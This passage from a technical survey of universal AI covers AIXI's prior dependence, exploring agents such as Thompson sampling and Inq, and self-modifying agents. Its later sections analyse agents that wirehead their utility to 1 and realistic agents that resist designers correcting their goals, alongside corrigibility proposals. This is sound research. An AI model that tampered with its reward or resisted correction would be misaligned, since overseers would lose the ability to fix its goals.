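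Every program on U now has 2^m versions on U′, one for each string, all with equal weight. Suppose that in one environment on U, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 0 gives none. On U′, half the weight goes to versions that flip the first action, so both actions have an expected reward of 1/2. The agent may learn from its reward whether its first action was flipped, but not whether its second will be, because a separate bit determines that. Whatever the agent does, the actions that reach the program are distributed like fair coin flips, so the agent's choices don't affect the probability of any percept during its lifetime.

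Under what Leike and Hutter call the indifference prior, every policy is optimal, including one that ignores all evidence. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties, which its definition does not specify.

The example is rather contrived, because U′ has no programs of m bits or fewer and must be designed for a particular lifetime. If the agent lives longer than m steps, its later actions are not scrambled and policies differ in value again.

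### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's other construction works for infinite lifetimes too, and can make AIXI follow almost any policy one likes. Choose a computable policy π, however foolish, and a small number ε. Start from any universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 at that step and at every later one. A new mixture combines the two:

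ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

ξ′ is still a universal mixture, because every environment with positive weight in ξ also has positive weight in ξ′. (The weights may add up to less than 1.) The theorem is that after any history in which the agent has followed π, if the value of π in ξ is greater than ε, the only optimal action under ξ′ is the one π prescribes.

If ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.5 for ν and 0.05 for ξ, so the agent's relative belief is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.909, in ν and about 0.091 in ξ. If the agent departs from π, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so departing is worth at most 0.091. If it stays with π, the two environments are identical and its value is the value of π in ξ, which by assumption exceeds 0.1, so the agent stays.

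Experience cannot change this while the agent follows π, because ν and ξ then give every percept the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their relative weights at 0.909 and 0.091, even after a million steps. Only departing from π could show that ν is wrong, but the agent's belief in ν keeps it from departing. AIXI will consider departing only if the value it expects from following π falls to 0.1 or below, because it then has little to lose.

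Suppose there are two levers, one paying 0.2 and the other 1, and π always pulls the first. Once the agent has learned what the first lever pays, its estimate stays close to 0.2, which is above 0.1, so the agent never tries the second. Leike and Hutter also consider a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third bit right, an AIXI dogmatic about π earns 1/3 per step, while guessing at random would earn 1/2.

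A growing effective horizon helps in an ordinary bandit but not here, because in ν the agent loses all future reward after a single departure. A growing horizon is enough for a class of ergodic decision processes because they contain no inescapable hell.

A small enough ε brings AIXI's value arbitrarily close to that of π in every environment at once. Nearly all the discount weight falls on a finite number of steps, which allow only finitely many histories. In each of these histories π has a positive value in ξ, so some ε is smaller than all these values, and with that ε AIXI copies π for all of those steps. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every deterministic policy there is a universal prior under which it is the only optimal policy.

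### Pareto optimality and intelligence scores

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever universal prior it uses. This property doesn't distinguish AIXI from a foolish policy, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

To see why, suppose a policy π′ does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. Then the two policies choose different actions after some history that both can reach. We can build an environment that first reproduces the percepts of that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π does better than π′, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, since its program needs to store only one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddies" of π, and even a policy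 of doing nothing has them.

To rank policies, one therefore has to weight the environments. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter defined the intelligence of a policy as its value across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν).

Υ(π) is meant to capture an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Because value is linear, Υ(π) equals V(π, ξ), the value of π in the mixture ξ. AIXI therefore gets the highest possible score, provided the agent and the test use the same universal machine.

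If AIXI and the test use different machines, AIXI can score close to the minimum. A policy that minimises expected reward in the mixture gets the lowest score. That policy is uncomputable, but a computable one can score as close to it as desired by storing the minimising policy's actions for the first k steps in a table, with k large enough, and acting arbitrarily afterwards. An AIXI with a prior dogmatic about this computable policy will behave in nearly the same way, so it will also score close to the minimum on the original test.

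One can also leave AIXI unchanged and change the weights on the environments used to score it. Suppose AIXI's first action is a. An environment in which starting with a leads to hell and starting with anything else leads to heaven gets weight 0.99, and all environments share the remaining 0.01 in the usual proportions. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. With a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing scores within any chosen margin of the maximum. The score is well defined once the machine is fixed, but differences between agents' scores may reflect the choice of machine more than the agents themselves.

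### Why prediction doesn't have this problem

Any universal machine can run the programs of any other by using an interpreter, a program of fixed length. If the interpreter has k bits, switching machines lengthens any description by at most k bits and raises the bound on the number of prediction errors by at most k. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that the probabilities two universal machines assign to any string differ by at most a constant factor. Researchers in algorithmic information theory therefore tend to treat the choice of machine as insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for all universal machines.

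This helps an acting agent little, as the dogmatic prior shows. Leike and Hutter calculate that running the original machine's programs on the dogmatic one takes −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is four bits for ε = 0.1. A predictor that switched to the dogmatic machine would therefore risk about four more errors in total, while an acting agent might keep choosing the worse lever forever.

The constant factor does carry over to values. With four extra bits, a policy worth 0.9 under the old prior is worth at least 0.9/16, or about 0.056, under the new one. But AIXI must choose between policies, and this lower bound still allows a bad policy to rank above a good one. Unlike a predictor, AIXI may then never see the evidence that would correct the ranking.

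A bad machine can also harm prediction in the short run. On the machine that scrambles actions, every program has more than m bits, so the error bound allows a mistake at each of the first m steps. The prediction errors eventually stop, but AIXI has no corresponding guarantee.

### The search for a natural machine

One objection is that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural and suggest using them to test proposed definitions of a natural one. No definition has yet succeeded. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines using the lengths of the programs they need to simulate one another. He considered a random process that moves from one machine to another with probabilities that depend on those lengths. The machines it visited most could have counted as natural if the process had settled into a stable distribution, but Müller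 found that none exists.

Another proposal is to pick a reference machine and accept only machines with short interpreters to and from it. This rules out the scrambling machine for long lifetimes, because running the reference machine's programs on it takes m extra bits. The proposal is much less effective at ruling out dogmatic priors. The interpreter in one direction is only about four bits long for ε = 0.1. The length of the other depends mainly on the descriptions of the reference machine, π and ε, so a simple dogma such as "always pull the left lever" adds very little. Leike and Hutter's more basic objection is that the proposal only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine.

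Averaging over universal machines still leaves a choice of prior. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies a predictor with a prior over universal machines as well as over programs. If the prior over machines covers all universal machines, averaging can produce exactly the same priors as single machines can. The paper concludes that if some group of machines is especially suited to induction, the weights within that group cannot be arbitrary.

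*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes instead that researchers agree by convention on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people can settle on because it stands out. They would choose it so that the programs used in their proofs are short. The constants in their theorems would then be small, and the exact choice of machine would matter little. This is reasonable for the prediction results it is meant for. For agents, an agreed machine would make intelligence scores comparable, but someone would still have to show that AIXI would explore under that machine's prior.

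### AIXI as a relative standard

Hutter wrote in his 2005 book that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". Leike's thesis concludes that all remaining optimality results for AIXI are either trivial or dependent on the prior, and that AIXI is therefore a relative theory of intelligence. Leike and Hutter still allow that it may serve as a gold standard for AI. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2017 survey by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, describes AIXI as a model of a maximally intelligent agent, but one that is "flawed in important ways".

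AIXI has a clear meaning as a standard relative to a prior. It shows what an agent with those beliefs and unlimited computing power should do, and a practical agent with the same beliefs can be judged by how close it comes. The negative results don't affect this use, but they do mean that the standard is only as good as the beliefs.

Recent work mostly treats AIXI in this way. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Hutter, Legg and Orseau, calls AIXI the best current understanding of machine intelligence in the limit. It says that AIXI has the highest expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but not the highest in each one. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* is less precise. It describes the theory's agent as "performing optimally across all computable environments",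 which Orseau's theorem rules out unless the phrase refers to the weighted average.

Other researchers are extending the model. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a general utility function over histories and proves that an optimal policy still exists if the function is continuous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops the separation between agent and environment, so the agent must predict its own actions as well as its percepts.

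Genewein and colleagues write that people often consider the choice of machine irrelevant, because an interpreter adds only a constant overhead, but that it may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. This could help even against a dogmatic prior if the data include cases where somebody departed from π, since a single non-zero reward after a departure refutes ν, and an agent that learns only from its own actions would never collect that evidence.

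## Agents that explore enough to become optimal

AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be worth the reward it gives up, so it may stop exploring too soon. Other agents explore more than is optimal under their own beliefs, and some of them provably approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Their success depends on how strong a form of optimality is required and how fast their effective horizon grows.

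### Three grades of asymptotic optimality

An agent's shortfall is the difference between the optimal value and its own value, given its history so far. The agent is asymptotically optimal over a class of environments if, on the histories it produces itself, this shortfall tends to zero in every environment in the class. Lattimore and Hutter defined a strong and a weak version in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) also uses a third version, optimality in mean.

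- Strong: the shortfall tends to zero with probability 1.
- In mean: the expected shortfall at step t tends to zero as t grows.
- Weak: the average of the shortfalls at steps 1 to t tends to zero with probability 1.

A strongly optimal agent is also weakly optimal and optimal in mean, but neither of those two conditions implies the other, because they allow different mistakes. For example, suppose a bandit has one arm that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0, under geometric discounting. An agent that pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly optimal, since the fraction of steps on which it makes a mistake tends to zero. It isn't optimal in mean, because it falls short of the optimal value by at least 1 − γ at each of those steps.

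Now suppose that at each step 2^k the agent decides, with probability 1/k, to pull the bad arm until step 2^(k+1). The chance of a mistake at any given step tends to zero, so this agent is optimal in mean. But the sum of 1/k is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent makes this decision infinitely often. By the end of each such stretch, it has spent about half its steps or more on the bad arm, so it isn't weakly optimal.

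As in Hutter's discounted theorem, an agent in an inescapable trap has no shortfall and counts as optimal.

### Why exploration has to last a whole horizon

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments if the discount weights are computable. Their proof uses two actions, up and down. In the first environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0. If a policy goes down throughout a stretch that carries a quarter of the remaining discount weight, its value at the start of the stretch is at most 3/8, when it could be 1/2. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy can do this only finitely many times, because the gap between its value and the optimal value must shrink to zero. With γ = 0.99, such a stretch is 29 steps long, so after some step T the policy never goes down 29 times in a row.

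The second environment is identical to the first up to step T. From then on, once an agent has gone down 29 times in a row, it receives a reward of 1 each further time it goes down. The policy never unlocks this reward, so it receives the same percepts as in the first environment and its value stays at most 1/2. Always going down from any point onwards would have a value of about 3/4.

Going down 28 times in a row would have revealed nothing. An environment can hide its best rewards behind any plan short enough to matter to the agent, so the agent must sometimes follow a plan for a whole effective horizon. It must do this infinitely often, because the reward may become available at any time.

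The proof relies on a definite step T after which exploration stops, but a randomised policy need not have one. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores less and less often but never stops, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

Lattimore and Hutter conclude that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal under the discount weights 1/(t(t + 1)), because the horizon grows too fast. Half of the remaining weight at step t lies in the next t steps. An agent that explored for all of those steps would then have spent half of its steps so far exploring. If it kept doing this, its average shortfall would not tend to zero, but if it stopped, it would miss rewards that it can reach only through such long tests. In ergodic decision processes, a growing horizon helped the Bayes-optimal policy because it made experiments worthwhile. Here the agent explores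 anyway, and a longer horizon means it has longer plans to test.

Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for deterministic environments with geometric discounting. It lists all the environments and acts optimally for the first one consistent with its history. At each step t, it also has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of random actions that lasts log t steps. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, and random actions will sooner or later match the optimal plan by chance. If the horizon is 459 steps and the logarithm is natural, the bursts are too short to cover it until about step 10^199.

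### BayesExp

BayesExp replaces the random bursts with bursts of exploration aimed at information gain. Lattimore and Hutter introduced it, and Leike later revised it. Information gain is the amount by which new percepts change the agent's beliefs, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs afterwards and before. The agent works as follows.

1. It calculates the largest information gain it can expect from any policy over the next effective horizon.
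2. If this exceeds a threshold, it follows the most informative policy for that whole horizon, whatever the cost in reward.
3. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action and returns to the first step.

The threshold falls towards zero as the agent ages. In the earlier bandit, the Bayes-optimal policy never tries the second arm, which has a 1 per cent prior probability of giving a reward of 1. Pulling that arm once has an expected information gain of about 0.08 bits. This gain stays the same until the agent pulls the arm, so BayesExp pulls it once the threshold is below 0.08.

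If the prior has finite entropy, the agent has only a finite amount to learn, so its bursts of exploration become rarer. Between bursts, it has little left to learn about any course of action, so its value estimates are nearly right even for actions it seldom takes. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but weights of 1/t² do not.

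### Thompson sampling

In 1933 William Thompson proposed a simpler way to explore in bandit problems, which Leike, Lattimore and colleagues adapted to general environments. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, updates its beliefs and draws again. In the same bandit, each draw has a 1 per cent chance of selecting the environment in which the second arm gives a reward of 1, so the agent takes 100 draws on average to try that arm.

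They prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment, with no condition on the horizon. The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian agent's predictions about the results of its own behaviour become accurate. For every environment that keeps a share of the agent's belief, the agent follows that environment's optimal policy with a probability that doesn't vanish, so its predictions for all those policies become accurate too. Let μ be the true environment and ρ the one the agent has drawn. With high probability, μ and ρ then nearly agree on the value of each other's optimal policies. μ's optimal policy is worth almost as much in ρ as in μ, and ρ's optimal policy is worth at least that much in ρ. Since ρ's optimal policy is worth almost the same in μ, following it loses the agent little value.

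Committing to a drawn environment for a whole horizon prevents strong optimality. Leike and colleagues give an example in which a safe action gives a reward of 1/2, while a risky action, taken twice in a row, may lead to a better reward from some unknown step onwards. The true environment never gives this better reward, but the agent keeps drawing environments that do. Each time, it takes the risky action once and must then take it again, although turning back would be better. With γ = 0.99 this lowers the value by only about 0.005, but it happens infinitely often and the loss never shrinks. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the agent is weakly optimal. Later papers by Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter describe it as weakly optimal, but they cite this paper, which proves optimality in mean.

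Thompson sampling can also lose a lot of reward. Suppose that one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 0.999, and that exactly one of 1,000 other arms gives 1 while the rest give nothing. Leike and colleagues calculate that over 1,000 steps, the Bayes-optimal policy under their discounting stays with the first arm and loses 1 unit of reward in total, while Thompson sampling loses about 500.

Thompson sampling also earns nearly optimal average reward in the long run if mistakes are reversible. To define this condition, compare an agent that behaves optimally throughout with one that behaves as badly as possible up to step t and optimally afterwards. The environment is recoverable if the difference in value between them approaches zero as t grows. In every recoverable environment, the average reward of Thompson sampling approaches that of the best informed policy, provided the discount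 weights are positive and decreasing and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

### Inq and strong optimality

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) settled the open question of whether any randomised policy could be strongly optimal by presenting one, called Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). Like BayesExp, Inq looks for informative plans, but it never commits to one. For every length m, it considers the most informative m-step "expeditions" that begin now or are already under way. It takes the next action of each with a probability proportional to the expedition's expected information gain, capped at 1/(m²(m + 1)). Otherwise, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

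To complete a ten-step expedition, Inq must choose to continue it at each step, with a probability of at most 1/1,100 each time. It therefore completes a given ten-step expedition through these choices alone less than once in 10^30 attempts. This inefficiency is deliberate, because an agent that committed to long expeditions, as Thompson sampling does, would suffer a sharp drop in value each time. Inq's probability of exploring at any step tends to zero, and so does the value it loses by exploring.

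Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting. They suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal, because its horizon might grow faster than it can learn. In tests on small grids, an approximation of Inq did about as well as BayesExp. It beat Thompson sampling on a 20 × 20 grid, where the Thompson sampling agent often sampled a reward location beyond the reach of its six-step planner and then moved at random.

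### Learning the value of one's own policy

The Bayesian agents above plan using a model of the environment. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposed Self-AIXI, which still learns such a model but replaces most of the planning with predictions of its own behaviour. It keeps one mixture over environments and another over policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. It estimates the value of taking each available action now and behaving as predicted from then on, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

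Although the agent optimises only the current step, each choice is at least as good as the behaviour it predicted of itself. The choice then becomes part of the history from which the agent makes its next prediction. This improves the predicted policy, which improves the estimates, and the process repeats.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's value in the mixture of environments converges in expectation to AIXI's. The proof assumes that the agent is "sensible off-policy", roughly that its expected shortfall isn't much larger after actions it would not normally take. They conjecture that this assumption holds outside some exotic classes. Even if it does, an agent that converges to AIXI shares AIXI's failures of exploration. Kim and Lee remove the assumption by making the agent take a random action with a small fixed probability, which makes it optimal up to a small error that depends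 on this probability.

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, predicts its return directly from its history and the action it is considering, without a model of the environment. The return is the discounted sum of its rewards over the next H steps. At each step, AIQI does the following:

1. It goes back over its history and writes the return that followed beside some of its past actions, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. A return is known only after H steps, so it labels every N-th action, with N at least H. It keeps N such records, each with a different starting point, so that one of them fits every step.
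2. From the appropriate record, a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors gives a probability distribution over the return for each available action.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest average predicted return. With a small probability τ it instead picks an action at random.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, which means that, with probability 1, its shortfall eventually stays within any tolerance ε chosen in advance. It is the first model-free agent with such a guarantee in general environments. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, suitable settings are a random choice once in 10,000 steps, returns rounded to 0.0001, H = 917 and N = 1,307.

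The proof shows that the predicted returns converge to the true ones, so AIQI eventually takes nearly the best action for one step, given how it will behave later. If it does this at every point along a long path, it is nearly optimal overall. This step of the proof also needs the predictions to be right on paths that AIQI rarely takes, and the fixed τ ensures that it takes every path of a given length infinitely often. With two actions and the settings above, the guaranteed chance of following a given 390-step path is only about 1 in 10^1677. The error ε cannot vanish because the random actions never stop.

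AIQI also lacks the self-optimising property. Kim and Lee show that, on a history generated by another policy, it can fall short of the optimum by more than a small fixed tolerance.

### A world that contains the agent

The guarantee for AIQI also requires its class of predictors to include the true distribution of its returns. That distribution depends on AIQI's behaviour, which in turn depends on the predictors. This is a form of the grain-of-truth problem, which the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. Bayesian players learn to predict one another only if each gives positive probability to what the others actually do. If all the players are Bayes-optimal, the class of policies they consider possible must contain the Bayes-optimal responses to beliefs about that same class.

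Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small class with this property for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each policy in the class cooperates until a certain step, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any beliefs about such opponents is also in the class. Adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, can put the best response outside the class. AIXI has the same problem with its larger class. It isn't computable, so a world containing a second AIXI is generally not in that class.

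Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solve the problem with reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may flip coins and may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if that probability is above p, and no if T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. In the remaining cases, where the probability is exactly p or T might never produce an output, the oracle may answer at random.

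Random answers let the oracle avoid the liar paradox. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering no is also wrong, because the program then always outputs 1. But if the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where any answer is allowed.

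With such an oracle, the class of policies can include everything a program with access to the oracle can compute. An agent can compare two actions by asking the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when the first action is worth more. If the actions tie, the oracle's answer settles the choice, possibly at random. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore computable with the same oracle, so both the policy and a world that contains it belong to the class. Kim and Lee obtain AIQI's grain of truth in this way. Leike and colleagues also show that some reflective oracle is limit computable. The solution assumes that all the agents share one oracle, so that they agree on how it settles cases where its answer is not fixed in advance.

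A grain of truth makes accurate prediction possible, but a Bayes-optimal player in an unknown game may still explore too little. Players that use Thompson sampling converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) supply a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, noting that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved one. Plain Bayesian players also converge if they know the rules of a repeated game and are uncertain only about one another. Wyeth and colleagues also construct a version of Self-AIXI with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which the 2023 paper had left for later.

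In these models, the agent still treats its choice of action as separate from the world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the agent also predicts its own actions, so its choice can be evidence about what other agents will do. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other copy gets 0. Defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other copy does. But if the agent thinks the other copy will make the same choice with probability p, it expects 0.6p from cooperating and 1 − 0.8p from defecting, so it cooperates when p is above about 0.71.

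This changes what "optimal" means. The agent follows evidential decision theory and chooses the action that would be the best news about the world, whereas causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. The 2025 paper again uses reflective oracles to secure a grain of truth, and proves that its agents converge to an approximate equilibrium in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs. Those beliefs include the supposed link between the agent's choice and the others' choices, so this guarantee differs from asymptotic optimality in a fixed environment.

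### Exploring what cannot be undone

Cohen, Catt and Hutter object to asymptotic optimality as a goal in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They assume that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no way for the agent's value to approach the maximum of 1. A strongly optimal agent must then carry out every computable plan of fixed length infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If it carried out a plan there only finitely often, some computable environment would agree with everything the agent had seen but lead to heaven after one more attempt. The agent would never make that attempt, so it would not be optimal in that environment.

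Suppose that some plan, in some recurring situation, destroys the agent with probability at least 0.01. The agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500 attempts, and it will make infinitely many attempts if it can. So with probability 1, it is either destroyed or loses all such opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen et al. call the second outcome incapacitation, since a capable agent in the real world would normally be able to harm itself. A slightly weaker theorem holds for weakly optimal agents. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq are destroyed or incapacitated even if a heaven exists. AIQI is no safer, because its random actions alone make it carry out every plan of fixed length infinitely often.

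One reply is to assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, as much of reinforcement learning theory does. The objectors answer that this assumes the danger doesn't exist, and that an algorithm designed for recoverable worlds may fail catastrophically in others. A second reply is to accept that an agent should sometimes stop exploring, as AIXI does. The objectors find this reasonable given the theorem. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and never testing it.

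A third possibility is to narrow the class of environments. The theorem applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. An agent that knew from the start that no reward lies beyond a cliff would have no reason to jump, but someone would have to give it that information, and the information would have to be correct.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. If the horizon is bounded, Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers tends to zero. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 units of reward at every later step. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at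 random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred on about 7 per cent of steps and earned more reward on average than BayesExp, Thompson sampling, Inq and the mentor itself. The guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, since matching a poor mentor may still leave Mentee far from optimal. It also doesn't make Mentee safe in general, because Mentee can still enter a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

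## An ideal agent that can rewrite its own policy

The agents discussed so far never change their policies. They can learn, but the policy already fixes how they respond to what they learn. A robot that can reach its own circuits, or a program that can edit its own files, could replace its policy. Suppose such an agent has unlimited computing power and always finds the action it values most. Whether it damages itself then depends on how it values a future in which it follows a different policy.

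### Actions that name the next policy

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) splits each action into two parts. One part affects the world as before, and the other specifies the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that never changes its policy specifies its current one again at every step.

The model uses names for policies because an action cannot contain an arbitrary policy. A policy assigns an action to every history, so there are always more policies than actions, and some policies have no name. If the names are programs, the agent can switch to any policy that a program can compute. Ordinary learning doesn't count as a switch, because an agent that keeps revising its estimates of each action's value still follows one fixed rule from histories to actions.

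In a second version of the model, the action specifies the agent's next utility function. A utility function gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of these numbers. A reward-maximising agent is the special case in which the utility is the latest reward. After its utility function changes, the agent follows a policy that is optimal for the new one. The agent can still adopt any policy, because every policy is optimal for a utility function that gives 1 whenever the latest action agrees with that policy and 0 otherwise.

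Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can make any rewrite at any step and knows what each rewrite does. They also assume that rewrites affect percepts and utility only through the actions they lead to, so the utility function doesn't penalise rewriting itself. A penalty would also deter useful changes, such as switching to a faster program with the same behaviour, and it would be hard to write an exception for only those changes.

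Under these assumptions, an ideal agent gains nothing by rewriting itself. Suppose it plans to follow a cautious driving policy until it sees a red light and then rewrite itself to follow a bold one. The single policy "cautious before the red light, bold after it" produces the same actions in the world and has the same value. Any plan of rewrites corresponds to a fixed policy like this, so some optimal policy never rewrites itself, though this doesn't show that every optimal policy avoids harmful rewrites.

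### Three ways to value a rewrite

Let h be the history, a the action and h′ the history one step later. Let u and π be the present utility function and policy, and u⁺ and π⁺ the ones in force after the action. Everitt and colleagues compare three definitions of the value Q of an action:

- Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u⁺(h′) + γV(π, h′) ]
- Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γV(π, h′) ]
- Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γV(π⁺, h′) ]

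V is the value of everything after the first step, calculated in the same way. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step, while ignorant and realistic agents judge the whole future by their present utility function. An ignorant agent assumes that it will choose all its later actions using its present policy, even after it has selected another, while a realistic agent expects to use the new one. These values are plain discounted sums, so the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99.

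Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose good play earns an average reward of 0.6 per step. After the change, the agent values all moves equally, so suppose it types them roughly at random and earns an average of 0.05.

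| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | 60 | 5.55 |

The hedonistic agent gives itself a utility of 1 at every step and stops caring about chess. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well whatever it types, so it values the two options equally. The realistic agent counts 0.6 for the present move and then 0.05 per step for the weak player that replaces it. The total is 0.6 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.55, so it keeps playing chess.

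### The three theorems

The theorem on hedonistic agents is that always setting the utility function to the constant 1 is optimal after every history, since each step then counts as 1 and no policy can do better. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts which policy will choose its later actions, because it will judge those actions by the new utility function.

Two policies that differ only in the successor they name at one step provably have the same ignorant value. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore keep its current policy or switch to a disastrous one, depending on how it breaks ties. It might also wreck its own hardware by accident, because it doesn't consider how the damage will affect its later actions.

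The theorem on realistic agents concerns one whose initial policy π₁ is optimal by the realistic definition. At every step t of the history the agent produces, the action chosen by the policy then in force, πₜ, is worth exactly as much as the action π₁ would have chosen:

Q(h, πₜ(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h)),

where Q uses the original utility function throughout. The proof goes step by step. Suppose πₜ acts optimally but names a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible percept. The successor does no better than π₁ after any percept and worse after that one. Every percept has positive probability in the model, so naming the successor has a lower value than naming π₁. This contradicts the assumption that πₜ acts optimally.

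The agent may still rewrite itself in ways that make no difference, such as adopting a program that chooses differently between equally good moves or one that would blunder in positions it can no longer reach. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one optimal policy never rewrites itself, which is also true for ignorant agents. The stronger result matters for safety because an agent may follow any of its optimal policies.

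Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals. The theorems show that an agent does this only if it judges a rewrite by its present utility function and foresees that its successor will act on the new policy. Both conditions must hold before proof becomes relevant. A hedonistic agent could easily prove that setting its utility to 1 is its best action. A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof, as the Gödel machine does, is therefore only as safe as the definition of value in its proofs.

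### Preserving the wrong goal

A realistic agent preserves the utility function it starts with, even if its designers got it wrong. If it expects a value of 60 with its current function and only 20, judged by that same function, after the designers correct it, it has reason to give up almost 40 to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues expect such resistance, although in their model only the agent can change its utility function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) extends the point to the people who set and enforce the goal, whom such an agent would treat as part of the environment to influence.

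*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes removing this incentive by having the agent follow the policy that would be optimal if updates through a designated channel left its goal unchanged. The agent then sees nothing to gain from blocking such an update. In effect, it is ignorant, in the sense above, of authorised changes only.

Realistic valuation is also a problem for the exploring agents of the previous section, because Thompson sampling and random exploration usually lower expected utility under the agent's own beliefs. An agent that explores this way but values rewrites realistically may therefore rewrite itself into one that doesn't explore, and lose its guarantee of asymptotic optimality. Similarly, if an agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, the agent may prefer to become one that stops learning.

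### Environments that read or change the agent

Everitt and colleagues built on work by Orseau and Mark Ring, who gave the environment access to the agent's program. In Orseau and Ring's *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), the environment can read the program but not alter it. Read access is enough to set up what they call the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can get an extremely high reward if it makes itself unable to do anything except a default action.

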